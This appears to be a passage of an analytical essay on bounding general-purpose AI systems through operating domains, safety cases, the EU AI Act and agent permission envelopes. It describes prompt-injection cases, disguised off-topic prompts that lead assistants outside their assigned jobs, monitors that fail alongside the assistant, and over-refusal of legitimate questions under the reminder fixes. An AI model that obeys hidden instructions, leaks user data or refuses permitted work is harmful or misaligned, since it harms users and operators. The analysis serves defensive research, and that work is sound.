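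The York researchers also accept a role for upstream work. Their BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) is a template for a safety case in which the argument about a general-purpose model is one module. The argument above it has to show that the whole system is safe inside its defined operating context and remains safe outside it. The top-level argument is an ethical one about who benefits and who bears the risks.

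In one of their examples, a satellite carries a neural network that looks for wildfires and alerts the emergency services. The satellite service has to locate each fire to within 200 m, raise the alarm within three hours of the fire's start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. It must not raise more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The numbers in this system argument come from what fire crews need and what the current service already achieves. Engineers could use the same requirements if they replaced this single-purpose network with a general-purpose image model, but no test of the model by itself would have produced them.

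### Safety cases for frontier models

Since 2024, frontier developers and the UK's AI Security Institute have adapted the safety case to general-purpose models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. A safety case is usually defined for a specific application in a specific environment, but Habli and colleagues observe that these new cases typically examine a model's capabilities apart from any specific deployment environment.

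In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) question whether safety cases for AI have enough in common with those in established industries to share the name. Advocates justify safety cases for AI partly by their long use in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if safety cases for AI leave out the methods those industries rely on.

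Their main objection is that the frontier cases start too late. A developer finishes a model, tests it, finds no dangerous behaviour and argues that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers also test engines, for example by simulating bird strikes, but they base their safety claims on decisions made throughout the design, with testing as one step among many. For a language model, those decisions might include removing dangerous material from the training data or rejecting a training method that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

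This criticism applies to statistics from failure-free test runs, because a frontier developer cannot define the population that its tests should sample. Evidence about how the developer built the model would add a second line of support, but the traditional process also depends on knowing where the system will be used, because safety engineers begin by describing the system and its context. A developer who does not know where a model will be used can explain why it removed nerve agent recipes from the training data, but can't show that the data contain enough hospital discharge letters.

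Feakins and colleagues also find it unclear which hazards a safety case should cover. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes, which it defines as events causing billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a developer giving a model a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the expected damage passes that threshold, and who decides. A model that flatters its users could psychologically harm many of them, and a safety case limited to catastrophes could omit that harm.

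The top-level claim in their worked example is that the frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument for this claim addresses two hazardous events. In one, the model provides capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and in the other it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For instance, a developer cannot remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse, adds guardrails, and names someone who accepts responsibility for the remaining risk.

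The example improves on a case that relies only on final tests. But two kinds of outcome set its boundary, and its top-level claim doesn't specify a job or a place of use. Even critics who insist on context seem to need named outcomes when they write an argument for a model without a specified context. They also acknowledge that frontier AI has no established standards from which to derive safety requirements, so it is unclear how much remaining risk the responsible person may accept.

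Safety cases also have weaknesses in the industries that have long used them. Habli and colleagues concede that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as regulation, and that companies adopt them mainly because they seem sensible. An inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft showed how a safety case can become a paper exercise. Adding a deployment context would make a frontier safety case easier to test, but it would not stop a company from writing the conclusion before the argument.

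### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the same gap. Much of it depends on a system's intended purpose, which includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider states. This is fairly close to a legal equivalent of an operational design domain. The intended purpose helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk and therefore which safety requirements it has to meet.

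*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) describes how the law came to have this structure. When the European Commission set out its approach in February 2020, public debate about AI mostly concerned single-task tools, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. GPT-3, which had no intended purpose, came out that June. The Commission's April 2021 proposal still relied on intended purposes, and lawmakers did not focus seriously on general-purpose systems until ChatGPT appeared. The paper discusses a draft of the Act, but the final version still treats single-task and general-purpose AI differently.

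According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their providers must take measures against attacks, including adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to cause an error. According to the Commission's *Recital 74* page, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Tamponi and colleagues were right that this sets no threshold. But an assessor who knows that a tool ranks job applicants can at least ask whether rewording a CV should be able to change the applicant's ranking.

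Under Article 15, an assessor needs to know a system's purpose to decide how robust it must be, but a model qualifies as general-purpose because it is not tied to one purpose. The Act's definition, which Wang, Selbst and colleagues quote, covers models that can do many different jobs competently, however their providers bring them to market.

For the most capable of these models, the Act imposes a different kind of duty. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. The text on activeMind.legal's *Article 55* page requires providers to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents, but Article 55 does not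 set an overall level of robustness that the model has to reach.

The two duties also have different start dates. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. The high-risk requirements, including Article 15, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for those inside other regulated products.

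According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment did not roll back anything already in force. The same website's *Article 55* page describes that article as unchanged since its adoption. As of October 2026, providers of the most capable models are therefore legally required to test them against attacks, but the Act's requirement that high-risk systems be appropriately robust does not yet apply.

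A general-purpose model can come under both duties once somebody gives it a purpose. Wang, Selbst and colleagues point out that a company that changes a system's purpose can become its provider under Article 25. A firm that sets up a chat assistant to rank job applicants would then have to state that purpose and, from December 2027, show that the system is robust enough for it.

The firm may know very little about the model it has become responsible for. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) addresses a similar difficulty for engineers who put closed models into safety-critical products, such as assistants that talk to patients. The way developers build these models can be too complex for assurance methods that assume a specific context. If the developer replaces the model behind the firm's ranking tool with a newer version, the firm's old test results describe a system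 it no longer uses.

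## What would an operating domain for a general-purpose AI system contain?

A Level 3 car can detect that it has left its operational design domain because the domain consists of conditions that sensors can measure, such as rain, light and speed. A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can also write down the conditions in which the product should work. But if no component can detect when those conditions no longer hold, the product can't stop or request help. Its users then have to monitor the conditions themselves, as the driver of a Level 2 car does.

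Researchers and one government agency have proposed what an operating domain for general-purpose AI should contain. Most recent proposals concern AI agents, which use a model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks, usually with tools such as a web browser or a payment system. For an agent, the domain becomes an operating envelope that states what the system may do, with which tools, where, and with how much autonomy.

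### Five headings for an auditor

Khlaaf took the idea of an operational design domain from the car industry in 2023 and replaced its headings. Roads and weather gave way to five categories that could apply to any AI system. One of her examples is an image classifier for skin cancer that performs worse on darker skin:

| Category | What it covers | Entry for the skin-cancer classifier |
|---|---|---|
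| Application or domain | 17 fields, such as health, law and finance | Human health |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people who label data and people whom the data describe | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system through which the harm arises, such as its data, source code or interface | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | 19 characteristics, such as age, disability and religion | Race |
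| Assets | What the organisation could lose or damage, such as data, money or staff | Data |

The auditor also records the hazard's trigger and possible consequence, in this case a missed cancer. Khlaaf rates the example 2B, meaning critical severity and probable occurrence. The developer then takes measures against the hazard and the auditor rates it again, and they repeat this until no unacceptable risk remains.

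The categories help an auditor find harms that a performance test would miss. In another of Khlaaf's examples, workers who label hateful material for a training set suffer lasting psychological harm. This hazard would belong in the assessment even if the finished model were perfectly accurate.

Assessing each application separately, as Khlaaf wants, is a lot of work, though. She asks assessors to go through every category and consider how the entries interact. Counting only the main entries, a single application has 8 × 6 × 19 × 7, or about 6,400, combinations of user, vector, characteristic and asset. An auditor will have to decide which of them deserve attention. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard, so "probable" is a judgement rather than a measured rate.

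None of this would work as a runtime check. The categories have no limits attached, whereas a carmaker's table would give a figure for rain, such as 2.5 mm per hour. Adding limits would help only partly, because many entries describe things that were settled before anyone used the product. For example, the training data contain too few images of dark skin, and this stays true throughout the product's use, so a monitor would never detect a change.

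Some entries in an operating domain, such as the topic of conversation, can change during use. Software can check from a login whether the user is a doctor. It would be much harder to check whether a conversation with a health assistant has turned into legal advice, since a patient who asks whether her employer may see her diagnosis is asking about both health and law.

### A care home as a set of world states

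Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a machine should make the decision. Their position paper has no experiments, but it uses a running example of a care-home robot controlled by a language model. A caregiver tells the robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if they need it, and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

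Let W be the set of all states of the world that the robot could encounter in this deployment. The operational design domain is a certified subset of W, and Bensalem and colleagues describe it along five dimensions:

- **Physical:** the layout of the building, obstacles and how things move
- **Perceptual:** which sensors work and how well they can see
- **Contextual:** the time of day, how many people are present and which areas are closed
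- **Governance:** who may authorise what, and where particular policies apply
- **Social or normative:** privacy and restricted roles

The first three follow the standards for automated vehicles. The other two are additions for cases such as a corridor where the robot could drive safely but which the home closes to robots at certain hours.

An autonomy envelope sets how freely the robot may act inside the domain. It consists of an autonomy level L, a set of permitted actions and tools Π, and a time horizon H, after which the robot must stop at a checkpoint. All three can change with the state of the world. In a crowded corridor, for instance, the home might let the robot drive but not use its arm, and require a checkpoint every five minutes instead of hourly.

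During use, a component estimates the current state from the combined sensor data and checks whether the robot is inside its domain. For example, if Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, the robot skips it and notifies the caregiver. If the corridor to Room 12 is dim, it is still inside the domain as long as the robot drives slowly. If the robot leaves the domain, it goes into a minimal risk condition, as a self-driving car would.

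The same estimates must always produce the same verdict, so that an investigator can reconstruct a decision later. The verdict can still be wrong. For example, if nobody has recorded the procedure in Room 15, the robot will consistently classify the room as open.

How well the check works therefore depends on what each condition refers to. Many conditions can be checked with a clock, a light meter or a list of closed rooms. It is harder to check whether entering a room would violate someone's privacy, unless the staff turn that condition into something the robot can detect, such as a switch by the door. For an agent that works with documents, the state of the world would have to include the documents' contents, which a sensor like a light meter can't measure.

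### Three layers at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99

The operational layer, which compares the world with the domain, is the second of three. Before the robot observes anything, a user layer checks that the caregiver has authority to give the order and that the plan follows the order, including its rest periods. While the robot moves, a functional layer limits its speed and force and keeps it from hitting anyone.

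Each layer has a contract that guarantees a certain property with probability p if certain assumptions hold. That property then becomes an assumption in the next layer's contract.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three separately certified stages are needed, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Nobody can tell from a plan whether Room 15 is in use, or from a snapshot of the room whether the arm will later press too hard. This argument is convincing for a robot that receives an order and then carries it out, but less so for an office agent that chooses its next step after reading each email, because there is no complete plan to approve before the agent observes anything.

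Suppose the user, operational and functional layers hold with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99. Their failure rates are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The chance that at least one layer fails can't exceed the sum of these rates, so

Pr(all three hold) ≥ 1 − (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01) = 0.96

The bound holds whether or not the layers fail independently. The true value is 0.96 if no two layers fail on the same task, and 0.98 if the failures overlap as much as possible, since the whole can't do better than its weakest layer.

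Bensalem and colleagues use lower numbers in their illustration, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which give at least 0.77. The result rises to 0.857 if they assume that early checks remove plans that would have caused trouble later. They base the inputs loosely on published results for similar components and do not claim that any real robot achieves them.

They also propose a tighter lower bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, but this bound is wrong. If three layers all fail on the same 3% of tasks and nowhere else, the system works 97% of the time, but the formula gives 1 − 0.09 + 0.09, or 100%. The formula omits the probability that all three layers fail together, so it is an upper bound. The paper's own figures show the error, since the supposed lower bound is 0.830 and the exact value, on the same assumptions, is 0.826. The error does not affect the simple sum.

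A guarantee of 0.96 allows one failure in 25 tasks, which is a lot for a robot in a care home. Getting below one failure in 1,000 would require a failure rate of about 0.03% in each layer. Showing this for all three layers with 95% confidence overall would take about 12,300 trials per layer without a failure.

Those trials would have to be independent. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for language models, partly because each step depends on what came before and partly because the same instruction can lead to different plans. The second reason is weak, because a die can also give different results and its throws are still independent. A tester who resets the robot before every trial and counts whole tasks, not steps, may get close enough to independence. An agent that remembers earlier tasks is a harder case.

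The probabilities are also averages over the tasks that normally occur, and the paper deals mainly with safety rather than security. If several layers use the same language model, a single malicious prompt could defeat them all. Against an attacker who has found such a prompt, each layer might hold only half the time, and the formula would then give 1 − 1.5, a negative number that provides no guarantee.

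### Drift inside the domain

Bensalem and colleagues list drift as an open problem. The world may change after certification, or the model may start to produce new kinds of plans. If the developer replaces the model, the contracts can stay the same, but someone has to re-estimate all the probabilities.

A check on whether the robot is inside its domain will detect some of these changes, such as a new wing missing from its map, but not a change in how often permitted conditions occur. Suppose the functional layer fails on 0.5% of tasks in good light and 5% in dim light. If the home starts saving electricity and the share of tasks in dim light rises from 5% to 50%, the layer's failure rate rises from about 0.7% to 2.75%, much as the motorway feature's did with more rain. The check still places the robot inside its domain every time, but the guarantee for the three layers together falls from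 about 0.96 to about 0.94.

Their suggested remedy is a "robust" contract, under which a small violation of an assumption could weaken the guarantee only in proportion. Under an ordinary contract, the guarantee lapses completely if the corridor is slightly darker than the assumed minimum.

This requires a way to measure how large a violation is. Light can be measured in standard units, but there are no such units for a plan written in words. "Bring water if needed" and "offer a drink to anyone who is thirsty" share almost no words but mean nearly the same thing, while deleting "not" from "do not disturb" reverses the instruction. Bensalem and colleagues say that no measure of distance yet captures such differences in meaning well enough.

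### An agent that reports suspicious transactions

For an agent that works in a bank's computer systems, the physical surroundings hardly matter. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an envelope mainly by what the agent may do and what it may deal with. It has five parts, which they illustrate with an American anti-money-laundering analyst:

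| Part | Content for the analyst | What a monitor would have to determine |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions, Π | May flag transactions, file two kinds of official report and escalate; may not approve loans or execute trades | The name of the action |
| Domain scope, Σ | Money laundering, customer identity and sanctions | What the agent is reasoning about |
| Safety properties, Φ | Never tell a customer about a suspicious activity report; verify identity before accessing an account | What a message reveals, and the order of events |
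| Governance rules, Γ | Federal regulations and guidance from the authorities | Sometimes an amount, sometimes how a text applies |
| Autonomy level, Λ | Level 2 of 0 to 3: acts alone within its limits and escalates when uncertain | How uncertain the agent is |

They intend to derive these entries automatically from an ontology, which is a formal description of a field's concepts, roles and rules. An agent's run consists of states s and actions a, and it complies with the envelope if, at every step i,

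aᵢ ∈ Π, domain(sᵢ) ⊆ Σ, φ(sᵢ) holds for every φ in Φ, and γ(sᵢ, aᵢ) holds for every γ in Γ

The action must be permitted, the subject must be within scope, and every safety property and governance rule must hold. These four conditions do not include the autonomy level, so a Level 2 agent could satisfy all of them even if it never escalated anything, however uncertain it was.

Ordinary software can check the first condition by looking up the action in a list. The other conditions vary in how easily software can check them. A message that says "we have reported you" plainly breaks the safety property, but "I'm not able to discuss why your transfer is late" might also lead a customer to conclude, correctly, that they have been reported. A program can compare a transaction with the $10,000 threshold for a cash report. It is harder to recognise a customer who splits $18,000 into two deposits to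 avoid the report, because each deposit is below the threshold.

Some rules cannot be settled by checking each step. One of Tuan and Sanyal's examples requires the agent to eventually file a report whenever an amount exceeds $10,000. An agent that has not filed by the time of the transaction has not broken the rule, and without a deadline it never does, since it could always file later. Their proposed runtime monitor has a third verdict, "inconclusive", which would apply here, and it increases a watchdog counter each time it gives that verdict.

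An agent can also make a serious mistake while taking only permitted actions. Tuan and Sanyal ran a screening agent alongside the normal process at a Vietnamese bank, and it missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a setting removed the diacritics from Vietnamese names. Screening customers was the agent's job, so a check on its actions and topics would have found nothing unusual. Such a check would also miss an attacker who feeds the American analyst false evidence to get a business rival reported.

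### What the pilot measured

Tuan and Sanyal tested how best to write test scenarios for such agents. They used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, to generate 60 test suites of 30 scenarios each for fintech, banking, insurance and healthcare in the United States or Vietnam, varying how much information the model received. Another instance of the same model scored the scenarios on how many of 125 regulatory requirements they covered, how specific they were to the industry (from 1 to 5), and how many of 25 deliberately inserted faults they exposed when run.

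| Information given to the model | Requirements covered | Specificity | Faults exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 4.59 | 48% |
| The same, plus imaginary users and types of scenario | 33% | 4.53 | 53% |
| The same role and industry, plus text chunks from the ontology | 45% | 4.62 | 57% |
| The same role and industry, plus the structured ontology | 48% | 4.77 | 40% |

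The structured ontology covered significantly more requirements than the imaginary users did, and the difference also appeared when two other models were used as generators. The ontology also covered more than the plain prompt and the text chunks, but those differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It had the lowest figure for exposed faults, though the differences there were not significant either. All four methods covered about nine-tenths of a list of attack types.

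The ontology's scenarios were more specific than all the others, and the differences were statistically significant. But the largest difference was 0.24 points, and Tuan and Sanyal had decided in advance that a difference would need to be at least 1 point to matter in practice.

The paper also acknowledges that the same person designed the ontology and the checklist of requirements, and that a model judging its own scenarios may favour them. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. To its credit, the paper reports the unfavourable comparisons in full, but they leave little reason to prefer the ontology to ordinary text about the same rules.

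Most importantly, the pilot evaluated test suites and did not measure whether a monitor can tell when an agent leaves its envelope. The compliance rule is therefore defined, but there is still no evidence that anyone can apply it.

The tests are supposed to lead to a signed certificate for one version of the agent. An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios gets approval, one that passes at least 80% needs a human decision, and the system blocks the rest. The thresholds are illustrative, and no agent in the pilot reached 95%. Under these thresholds, an agent that reveals a suspicious activity report in one scenario out of 30 and passes the rest would get approval with a pass rate of 96.7%, even though the envelope prohibits ever revealing one. Even 30 passes out of 30 would be evidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

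### A guard for each small domain

A designer could also define the domain by what a simple device can recognise. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, develop this idea for self-driving cars under the name "micro-ODDs", which they take from earlier work. They think nobody can currently establish how a learned component will behave with the confidence that critical systems need, so they want conventionally engineered guards that can overrule the component.

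Bloomfield and Rushby would give a car several guards, each for a small domain, because a single guard for all driving has to be crude. A guard that brakes hard whenever radar detects something close ahead suits a traffic jam, but it may react too late on a motorway or stop the car for no reason. In their design, forward radar would trigger emergency braking in traffic, while on the motorway a camera system without AI would look further ahead and slow the car. A detector would recognise which domain the car is in and select the guard for it.

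These micro-ODDs need not match the domains that a carmaker would advertise, such as "town streets in dry weather". One might consist of any situation in which radar and brakes are sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the detector's task is simple enough to perform without AI, or with a learned component that engineers could justifiably trust. They describe the architecture but do not report a test of it.

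The rate at which dangerous errors get through depends heavily on that detector. Suppose the main system makes one dangerous error in 1,000 situations, and the right guard misses one in 1,000 of those errors. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through in one situation in a million. If the detector selects the wrong guard 1% of the time, and the wrong guard catches nothing, the share of errors missed rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. A dangerous error then gets through in one situation in about 91,000, which is roughly eleven times as often.

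Bloomfield and Rushby introduce micro-ODDs for physical systems, but the idea would also suit some parts of an office agent's work. For example, payments below €200 to suppliers already on file form a small domain that a few lines of code can recognise. A guard could compare the amount and account number with the company's records, and require a signature for any payment outside the domain.

Other work is harder to divide. To choose between a guard for medical questions and one for legal questions, the detector has to understand the question, which probably requires a language model. The detector then has the same weakness that the guards were supposed to compensate for. A company could still use micro-ODDs for payments and leave conversations without an assured guard, as long as it doesn't claim to have assured both.

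### Tools and permissions in Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority similarly advises organisations to assess and bound the risks of agents before deploying them, by defining each agent's limits and permissions (*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, May 2026 version). It recommends, for example, restricting which tools and outside systems an agent can use, and giving each agent an identity so that the organisation can control and trace what it does.

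The framework separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools. An agent might work only in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't affect other systems, or it might have access to the company's databases or to outside services. Its access to a database might be read-only. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to decide how to pursue a goal. It depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and on how often a person has to approve its actions, which could be every time, only before a large payment, or never.

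Unlike most conditions in a car's domain, permissions can be enforced directly. A car has to detect rain and react to it, but a company can give an agent a read-only database account. The database will then reject any attempt to write, so no monitor has to recognise that the agent has left its limits. If the access control works, writes are blocked even when the model misunderstands its task or someone has manipulated it.

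Instructions do not have this advantage. Telling an agent to follow a procedure step by step will usually narrow what it does, but the model may misread the instruction, or an attacker may get the model to ignore it. Human approval falls in between. It can block an action whatever the model does, but IMDA warns that people tend to trust capable agents too readily and that constant oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale.

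Permission to use a tool also does little to limit an agent if the tool is broad. The framework gives the example of agents that operate a computer and browser as a person would. Permission to "use the browser" could cover both reading a train timetable and transferring money out of a bank account. The company would also have to restrict which websites, logins and payment details the agent can use.

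### Topics, actions, world states and uses

The proposals bound different things, and this largely determines whether a machine can check them:

| Proposal | What it mainly bounds | Can a machine check it during use? |
|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf's taxonomy | Uses | Hardly; it organises an assessment that people carry out |
| Bensalem and colleagues' domain and envelope | World states, then actions and time | Yes, where a sensor or a record shows the state |
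| Tuan and Sanyal's envelope | Actions and topics | Actions easily; topics and many of the rules only by interpreting language |
| Bloomfield and Rushby's micro-ODDs | World states that a simple detector can recognise | Yes, if someone can build the detector |
| IMDA's framework | Actions | Yes for permissions, not for instructions |

In the earlier example, hidden instructions tell an office worker's email assistant to forward her messages to a stranger. A bound on actions would prevent this if the assistant could read email but had no means of sending it or passing it on. A bound on uses would not help, because the company bought the assistant to summarise email. A bound on topics would not help either, because the forwarded messages are about the same projects as before. A bound on the state of the world would also fail if the company described that state by the time of day and who has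 logged in, since both would be normal.

But narrow permissions make the assistant less useful. The worker may soon want it to send replies, and the company then has to decide which recipients to allow. A mail server can enforce a rule that allows only addresses inside the company, but then the assistant can't answer customers. If the company instead allows "appropriate" recipients, someone or something has to judge each case.

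The attacker also may not need the assistant to take a forbidden action. The hidden text could tell the assistant to report that an unpaid invoice has been paid. The assistant would then do only what it is allowed to do, which is read the emails and summarize them, but the summary would contain a false sentence. To find the error, a checker would have to compare the summary with the emails. If the checker is a language model, it will also read the hidden text, which could mislead it too.

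## Does confining a general-purpose model to one job make its robustness claim bounded?

An online retailer wants a general-purpose model to answer only customers' questions about orders, deliveries and refunds. It can write these limits into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation, and rely on the model to follow them. It can also build limits into the software around the model, for example by capping how much the assistant can pay out. Many products do both, but a limit that works only if the model follows it supports a much weaker robustness claim than one that holds whatever the model does.

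### Staying on topic by instruction

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well models keep to a job set by a system prompt. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including ones for banking, medical appointments and human resources. Each prompt described the assistant's role, listed what it should answer and what it must refuse, included instructions for resisting attempts to override the prompt, and gave examples of good answers and refusals.

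Every assistant received 50 questions about its job and 3,351 off-topic ones. The off-topic questions were factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exams. A language model then rewrote each exam question to sound like part of the assistant's job while still asking the same thing. For the retailer's assistant, a physics problem about a falling stone might become a question about a parcel falling from a van. A second model judged that 98.6% of the rewritten questions had kept their content.

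The researchers tested 20 open models, which anyone can download, and six closed ones. All date from 2025 or earlier. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Accepted on-topic questions | Accepted plain off-topic questions | Accepted disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
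| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 1.1% | 62.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 92.1% | 22.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

Across the twelve open models in the main comparison, two from each of six developers, the average was 30% for plain off-topic questions and 74% for disguised ones. The pattern was the same in Chinese and Hindi, though the disguises worked somewhat less well.

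A company that tried only plain questions would have thought Qwen-3 about as well confined as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study's headline score also hides much of the difference. It is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for on-topic questions, A, and the refusal rate for off-topic ones, R, where R averages the plain and the disguised questions:

score = 2AR / (A + R)

A model that answers every on-topic question, refuses every off-topic question asked plainly and answers every disguised one has A = 100 and R = 50, so it scores 67. Qwen-3's 78 is less impressive than it sounds because it is only 11 points higher.

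Lei and colleagues conclude that models become easier to lead off topic when they reason before answering. Their figures support this only for plain questions. Across the seven sizes of Qwen-3 they tested both ways, reasoning lowered the average refusal rate from 70% to 50% for plain questions but raised it from 17% to 23% for disguised ones. Results also differed hugely between sizes, so it would be unwise to predict another model's behaviour from these averages.

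Accepting one off-topic question can make a model more likely to accept another. The researchers tested five open models in the human-resources assistant role, first asking a disguised off-topic question that the model was likely to accept, then another off-topic question. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% for plain questions and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones. Gemma-3 still refused nearly all the plain questions but far fewer of the disguised ones than before. All five models started with much higher refusal rates in this role than their averages across the 21 assistants, so the choice of role and the wording of its prompt seem to affect refusal rates a great deal.

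### Reminding the model of its job

Two of the proposed fixes add a sentence after the customer's message. One tells the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. With this reminder, Llama-3.3 accepted 14.6% of the disguised questions, down from 95.8%, and still answered 98% of the proper ones. The other fix tells the model to reduce the question to its shortest form before responding, which strips away some of the disguise. This helped Llama-3.3 less, as it still accepted 63% of the disguised questions, but it worked slightly better than the reminder for GPT-5, whose acceptance rate fell from 36.7% to 25.5%.

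Some of the gains came from models refusing too much, including many questions they were meant to answer. With the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 6% of disguised questions, but it also refused 43% of legitimate ones. In Hindi, Mistral answered only 19% of legitimate questions. The researchers also tried changing the models' internal activations directly, but the results were mixed, and each combination of model and job needed a separate search for the right settings.

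They tested the fixes on the same disguised questions as before. An attacker who knows about the added sentence can write a new disguise with it in mind, and Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that attackers do know.

Most of these off-topic answers would have done no harm. A bank's assistant that solves an algebra problem uses a little of the bank's computing time. Lei and colleagues treat such an answer as a sign that the operator has lost control of the assistant, so more serious limits may fail too. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and developers train models much harder to refuse dangerous requests than off-topic ones.

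Even the best results do not amount to a claim about attackers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.8% is the failure rate for one collection of about 70,000 disguised questions in English, all written by one model from the same 3,351 exam questions. Claude Opus 4.1's rate of 4.8% would give someone a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 tries, if the tries were independent. Lei and colleagues also report that a further disguise got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer coding questions outside their assigned jobs. Newer models may well do better, but the retailer would still be testing a sample of "everything that isn't about orders", which is no easier to list than everything a user might type.

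### A domain exit that looks like a delivery question

The retailer could add a monitor that checks whether the assistant is still doing its job. The monitor could be a learned model, which engineers call a neural guardrail, or a set of fixed rules written in code, called a symbolic guardrail.

Suppose the retailer's operational design domain includes the condition that only the retailer and the customer give the assistant instructions. A seller hides a sentence in a product page telling any assistant that reads it to put the customer's home address in its next message to the seller. A customer asks why her parcel is late, and the assistant opens the page and obeys the hidden sentence. The attack begins inside the domain, since looking up a late parcel is the assistant's job. Once the assistant follows the seller's instruction, that condition no longer holds and the system has left its domain.

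A neural guardrail has little evidence to use, because the customer's question is ordinary and so is an address in a message about a delivery. The only clear evidence is the hidden sentence, and to use it the guardrail must determine whether the sentence describes the product or gives an instruction. The assistant has just got this wrong, and a second language model reading the same page may make the same mistake.

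Even a good guardrail can be much less useful than its measured error rate implies if it fails on the same texts as the assistant. If the assistant obeys 5% of hidden instructions, the guardrail misses 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.25% of attacks get through. If half the texts that fool the assistant also fool the guardrail, 2.5% get through. An attacker who can test texts in advance will keep the ones that fool both.

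### Most agent benchmarks give no rule to break

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, argue that researchers rely too much on training and neural guardrails, which make unsafe actions less likely but cannot rule them out. They reviewed 80 benchmarks, published up to March 2026, that test the safety or security of agents with tools. Of these, 85% stated nothing that a tester could check an agent's actions against. That includes 61% that gave the agent no safety or security requirements and 24% that gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without explaining the word.

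Leaving a requirement unstated can make a test inconsistent. In one benchmark for customer-relations software, an agent is supposed to refuse a question about whether a sales lead is qualified, because answering would violate privacy. In another of its tasks, the agent is supposed to answer almost the same question. Hong and colleagues could not find one rule that fitted both tasks.

Only seven benchmarks stated verifiable requirements, and the remaining five were unclear. Of those seven, five had rules that applied to everything the agent did, and these were all for agents with one job, such as changing airline bookings. The other two had rules for particular tasks, and one of them was for a general-purpose agent.

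This fits the idea that a narrow job makes rules easier to write. The designer of an airline agent knows which tools it has and can go through what might go wrong with each. But a narrow job doesn't guarantee such rules, since 20 of the 25 benchmarks for single-purpose agents had no agent-wide rules that anyone could verify.

### Which rules can code enforce?

Hong and colleagues then examined which of the requirements for three such agents ordinary software could enforce. The airline agent and a voice assistant for cars came with written policies. The third, which handles medical records, had none, so the researchers used language models to generate one.

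Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%: 42 of the airline agent's 51, 17 of the car assistant's 18 and 34 of the medical agent's 57. All but five of the 93 needed only simple mechanisms, most often a check on a tool's inputs. For instance, the software compares the customer's identity with the ticket holder's before cancelling a ticket. Other simple mechanisms include a confirmation button that the model cannot press and a fixed message that replaces the model's own wording. The five harder cases required the software to track the order of events or the movement of information, for example to block every other tool until the user has logged in.

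The 74% covers only a few policies that someone had already written as rules, and it counts a trivial requirement the same as a vital one, so it does not measure the share of everything that can go wrong. The lower figure for medicine (60%) could reflect the subject or the way the researchers generated the policy.

The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but customers can ask in many ways. The airline could use code to block compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but some customers with a good claim would never type it.

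The researchers also ran the agents with and without the enforced rules. The model had the full written policy in its system prompt both times.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, without enforced rules | Task success without enforced rules | Task success with enforced rules |
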